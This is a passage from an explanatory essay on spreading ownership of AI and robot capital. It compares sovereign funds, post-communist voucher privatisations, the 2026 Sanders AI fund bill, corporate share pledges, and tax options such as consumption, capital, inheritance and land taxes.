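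Imas worries that a government could cut off a basic income. That is less of a worry with shares, because cancelling them would be more drastic, but a government could still tax the dividends heavily.

### Public funds in Alaska and Norway

Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The payment was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to a bill in the U.S. Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Over those years, a family of four received between $4,000 and $13,136 a year. Residents can't sell their claim on the fund and lose it if they leave the state.

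Politicians caused some of the variation. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money set aside for dividends, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature had to approve each payment like any other spending. In practice, the dividend is more like a small basic income than a shareholding.

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. This is good evidence about small payments, but it doesn't show what people would do if the payments were enough to live on.

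Norway's oil fund was worth about $2 trillion in late 2025, or around $350,000 for each Norwegian, and it owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year on average, or roughly $10,500 a person, through the ordinary budget rather than as cheques to citizens. The fund spreads income from capital widely, but it gives Norwegians little control over any one firm because it may not own more than 10% of a listed company's voting shares.

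Both places had oil to sell. A country without such a windfall would have to build its fund from taxes or borrowing, or take shares from companies. Suppose it saved 1% of national income every year, earned 5% after inflation and grew by 2%. After 30 years the fund would be worth about 47% of a year's national income, and paying out 3% of the fund each year would give each person only 1.4% of the average income. A fund built this slowly might be far too small if automation came within a decade or two.

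### When Russia and the Czech Republic gave shares to everyone

In the 1990s, two former communist countries tried a faster method, giving citizens the chance to own much of the nation's industry very quickly. Within a few years, a small number of people had gained control of many large companies.

From October 1992, Russia offered every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange it for shares in a state company, put it into an investment fund or sell it. Prices rose about 26-fold that year, and many people who needed money sold their vouchers. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, economists who worked on the programme, calculated that all of Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion at voucher prices, or about $80 a person.

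Ownership in Russia became concentrated for reasons beyond the sale of vouchers. In most companies, managers and workers had the right to buy 51% of the shares before outsiders could bid, and managers later bought many workers' shares cheaply. In 1995 and 1996, the government borrowed from a few banks and pledged its stakes in large oil and metals companies as security. It didn't repay the loans, and the bankers and their allies got the stakes for much less than they were worth. The economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky studied a set of industries and found that 22 business owners controlled about 40% of sales in them by 2003.

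Czech citizens paid about a week's wages for a booklet of points, which they could use to bid for shares. In the first round, in 1992, they handed about 70% of their points to investment funds. One group of funds, which used Harvard University's name but had no connection with it, promised people ten times their money after a year and a day. The people running some funds and companies then sold valuable assets to their own businesses at low prices, a practice Czechs called tunnelling.

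A ban on resale would have protected Russians who sold their vouchers in a crisis, when nobody knew what the vouchers were worth. It would not have prevented the loan scheme, because the state still owned the stakes involved. It also would not have stopped tunnelling. A family could keep every share and still lose nearly everything if a manager sold the company's best factory to a relative for a tenth of its value.

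Limits on reselling shares help only if courts also protect small shareholders. Under permanent limits, an investor who can't buy a large stake has little reason to supervise bad managers. A safer way to spread ownership of robots and AI might be to give people shares in a broad fund with a published market price and let them sell those shares only gradually.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders wrote the largest American proposal of 2026, the Senate bill that lists Alaska's dividends. It would tax AI companies in shares instead of cash. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips, large AI models or advanced robots. Its definition of robots mentions only commercial and industrial uses, so a company that made robots only for homes might escape the tax.

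Each company would have to issue enough new shares to give the government half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and a shareholder who owned 10% would then own 5%. Some companies would first have to separate their AI business from the rest, and the tax would apply only to the AI part.

Sen. Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to create an AI sovereign wealth fund, which his office expects to be worth $7 trillion, or about $20,900 for each American (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). If the AI companies' other shares are distributed like American shares in general, the fund would reduce the top 1%'s claim on these companies from about 51% to 26% and raise the bottom half's from under 1% to about 25%.

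The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year. Columbia Gorge News calculates that this is about $1,045 a person, but nobody would have a right to that sum. Congress would decide each year how much to spend and whether it goes to cheques, health care, education or housing.

Funding the payments could also be difficult. Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. If AI companies paid dividends of 1% of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $210 a person. Companies borrowing to build data centres may pay less.

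Sanders's bill for a sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies also covers shares issued later, although Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the tax as a one-time measure. Whenever a company sold new shares to investors, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. A company raising $10 billion would therefore have to give the fund shares worth another $10 billion. That would push companies towards borrowing and be hardest on young companies that can't yet borrow much.

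Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would choose the commissioners from lists supplied by the leaders of the two houses of Congress, with no more than four from one party. The directors they appointed could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit. This would give the public far more control than Norway's fund does, but seven people would cast half the votes in every large AI company.

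When Sanders released the text in June 2026, Roll Call thought it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

### Smaller stakes and gifts

The idea of a public stake has support outside the left. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vice-President JD Vance said President Trump supported giving Americans a stake in AI companies and preferred "pre-distribution" to cash. The government set a precedent in 2025 when it converted grants to the chipmaker Intel into about 10% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*.

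According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's leaders have outlined a plan for large American AI companies to each give 5% of their shares to a fund like Alaska's. Nobody knows whether the other companies would agree. If all the companies in Sanders's estimate took part, the fund would hold about $2,100 of shares for each American. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed capital accounts that would hold AI company shares for newborns, people starting work and workers at risk of losing their jobs, according to Hwang of the Korean site DigitalToday. Amodei has also said that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could fund a basic income, Euronews (2026) reports.

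In October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, cites a press estimate that the company was worth roughly $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. At that value, the 5% would be worth $75 billion, or about $220 for each American. If that value were the baseline, and the board added 2% after the company grew by half, the 7% stake would be worth about $158 billion.

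Americans would have no claim on this money. Anthropic would own the fund outright, and might give to charities or pay particular groups of people directly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported on 21 October that the company had not said who would oversee the fund or who would benefit. The fund therefore counts as philanthropy in Trammell and Ho's ranking, although it consists of shares.

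Elon Musk's plan gives shares to individuals. In October he offered American children SpaceX shares worth about $10.8 billion in total, roughly 1% of his holdings (Goswami, 2026, *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children*). A month later he doubled the offer to two shares per child (Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*). The shares would go into Trump Accounts, investment accounts the federal government created for children, which generally stay locked until the child turns 18.

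SpaceX will provide one of the two shares by issuing new stock, so its other investors will bear part of the cost. Lin (2026) writes in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* that Musk will provide the other after June 2027, when he becomes free to sell or give away his shares. The two shares together are worth about $255 per child. Tronco (2026) reported on 8 December in *Elon Musk urges parents to claim their kids' Trump Accounts* that Musk hoped to distribute the first shares within about a week. SpaceX had not said whether children with unclaimed accounts would get any shares, and those may well be the children whose families own the least.

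California has ordered a study of ways to expand worker ownership but has not committed any shares or money. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026) in May. It directs officials to study severance pay in the form of company shares and to look for ways to expand worker ownership, though it doesn't mention universal basic capital by name. It also calls for options that could include making AI companies spend part of their revenue on uses of AI that benefit the public. The review of severance was due by mid-November.

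| Proposal | Who would hold the shares | Approximate size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Federal fund | $20,900 of shares per American | Text released in June 2026, unlikely to pass |
| OpenAI's 5% plan | Government fund | $2,100 of shares per American | A sketch that may need an act of Congress |
| Anthropic's fund | A company that Anthropic owns | $220 of shares per American | Still needed stockholder approval on 21 October |
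| Musk and SpaceX | Children | $255 of shares per child | First shares expected in December 2026 |
| California's order | Nobody yet | No sum set | Officials told to report during 2026 |

Only the Sanders bill would noticeably change who owns AI companies. A child with $255 of shares earning a 5% return would get about $13 a year, and Musk would still have about 99% of his SpaceX stock.

### Which taxes would still raise money

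Taxes on wages and spending now provide most government revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, examine what happens to them as machines replace workers. They show that the most a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of output, is:

Maximum labour tax revenue = (1 − α)/[1 + ε(1 − α)]

Here α is the capital share, and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. The table assumes ε is 0.5, so a 10% cut in pay reduces hours by about 5%.

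| Capital share | Most that labour taxes could raise |
|---|---|
| 33% | 50% of output |
| 60% | 33% |
| 80% | 18% |
| 95% | 5% |

American governments collect taxes worth about 25% of output. If the capital share rose above about 71%, no tax on wages could raise that much. In practice, wage taxes would fall short sooner, because they raise the most revenue they can only at rates of 75% or more.

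Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption as long as people still consume most of what the economy makes. A constant 25% tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. In either case, someone with $100,000 can buy goods priced at $80,000 before tax. The consumption tax doesn't penalise saving, because the rate is the same whether people spend now or in ten years. Replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%.

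A tax on each robot or chip discourages firms from investing in them, while a tax on the service sold to consumers does not. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the tokens used by an AI tutor that a family pays for, but exempt those used by a bakery's bookkeeping agent, because the customer already pays tax on the bread. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) also propose a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale.

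A consumption tax raises little if owners reinvest nearly everything. If consumption fell to a fifth of output, collecting 25% of output would take a 125% tax on consumption. The tax also doesn't change who controls the machines. Trammell and Patel add that a flat rate wouldn't stop wealth from concentrating if large investors kept earning higher returns, and that under a progressive tax, the rich could postpone their spending until a government lowered the rate.

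Korinek and Lockwood accept that governments would have to tax capital itself if AI systems absorbed most of the economy's resources without people consuming them. They compare such a tax to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best rate depends only on how impatient people are and is about 4% of AI capital a year. It rises to about 11% if capital grows quickly and people are less willing to wait for a richer future.

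Governments could tax some profits, such as monopoly profits, at nearly 100% without discouraging investment, provided investors would have put in their money without them. But a company that succeeds after nine others have failed may also look unusually profitable, and taxing away its reward would discourage others from taking similar risks.

### Why capital taxes would cost more growth

In today's economy, a tax that reduces saving makes people poorer than they would have been but doesn't permanently slow growth, because long-run growth depends on new technology. If capital gets a third of income and saving falls by a quarter, standard growth theory implies that output ends up about 13% lower and then grows at its old pace.

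The loss is much larger when machines make more machines. In the earlier example, each dollar of capital yields $1.00 a year, a tenth of capital wears out annually, and owners reinvest 80% of their income, so the economy grows 70% a year. If the government takes a quarter of all income and the recipients spend it, investment falls to 60% of output and growth falls to 50%. After ten years, the economy is 58 times its original size instead of 202 times.

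People without capital would still prefer the tax, because they would receive a quarter of a smaller economy instead of nothing. The loss of growth also depends on how the money is used. If the government put it into a fund that reinvested 80% of its income, or gave people shares they couldn't quickly sell and spend, growth could stay close to 70%, unless the tax itself led owners to save less. This is a reason to prefer locked shares to cash even if poor people would invest wisely.

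### Capital that moves abroad

Owners can also avoid a tax by investing elsewhere. Factories rarely move, but new investment can go to another country while old machines wear out. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor then puts all profits from both countries into the one with the lower tax. If capital earns 5% a year, the investor will have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about eight years, but if it earns 100% a year, this takes about seven months.

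Today a low-tax country can attract only as many factories as it has workers to staff them. Robots would remove that limit, and might also work in international waters or in space, outside any country's tax system. Large countries can now pressure a tax haven with little harm to themselves, but a haven that attracted most of the world's new robots could soon have a bigger economy than theirs.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a high tax on capital would need an international agreement, and they aren't confident that countries could reach one. A country that stayed out would gain more than tax havens do now. But most advanced chips come from very few countries, so an agreement among those countries might be enough for a while.

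Public ownership partly solves the problem of companies moving production abroad, because a public fund with shares in a company collects dividends wherever the company builds its factories. But the other shareholders could start a new company abroad, in which the fund has no shares, and put their next investment into that.

### Inheritance and land

Inheritance taxes do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital, because people care more about their own future spending than about what they leave behind. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that people had meant to spend around half of the money they leave, but died earlier than they expected. They suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps with a grant to every baby.

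Rapid growth would weaken an inheritance tax. A family whose wealth grows 27% a year, as in an earlier example, doubles its fortune in about three years. A 50% tax once every 30-year generation would therefore set the family back only about three years, and a 90% tax fewer than ten. The tax would matter much more if returns stayed near today's levels. Governments would also have to apply it to trusts, which can hold a family's money after the original owner dies.

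Land can't leave the country, and a tax on it doesn't reduce the amount available. But assessors must separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system, or the tax will discourage farmers from improving their land. Korinek and Lockwood extend the argument for taxing land to other things that owners can't easily produce more of, such as radio frequencies, satellite orbits and some unique datasets.

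The main limit of a tax on land and other natural resources is that they bring in only about 5% of income. A tax that took all of that income would raise a fifth of what American governments now collect. If robots and solar farms made land scarce, the tax base would grow, and landowners would be an obvious target for taxation because they had done nothing to cause the boom.

### The case against redistribution

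Taxing capital too early could hurt the workers it is meant to help, because a tax that reduces investment also reduces pay while production still depends on labour. If labour remains scarce for decades, as the historical evidence would suggest, a heavy tax on robots and data centres could leave workers worse off than they would be without it. This objection weakens as machines become able to produce without people.

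Investors may also doubt a government's promise to take their shares only once. Korinek and Lockwood show that an unexpected tax on existing wealth is efficient in theory, because people can't undo investments they have already made. But they set it aside as impractical, because it looks like expropriation and investors may expect another. Buying shares at the market price, as Norway does, avoids this problem but costs the government much more.

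Redistribution can concentrate power as well as spread it. A government that owned half of every AI company would also regulate those companies, and might protect them from competitors to keep its dividends high. The Sanders bill forbids the commission to coordinate the conduct of competing companies and requires it to publish its votes, but a later Congress could remove those safeguards. People who worry more about the power of the state than the power of billionaires therefore have good reason to prefer shares in individual accounts.

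The American plans would also do little for people elsewhere. The Sanders bill would pay only people in the United States, and Musk's gift is for American children. Workers in poorer countries could also lose their jobs to automation, and their governments might have no large AI company to tax. Trammell and Patel think redistribution between countries would be more valuable in an automated world than it is now, but even less likely to happen.

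Some measures would widen ownership without taking anything from current owners. Antitrust remedies, repair laws and cheap credit can help people own machines. Trammell and Patel also suggest helping small savers pool their money and making it easier for fast-growing companies to list on the stock market. These measures would suit people with savings to invest, but those with no wealth would still need wages or a transfer to start.
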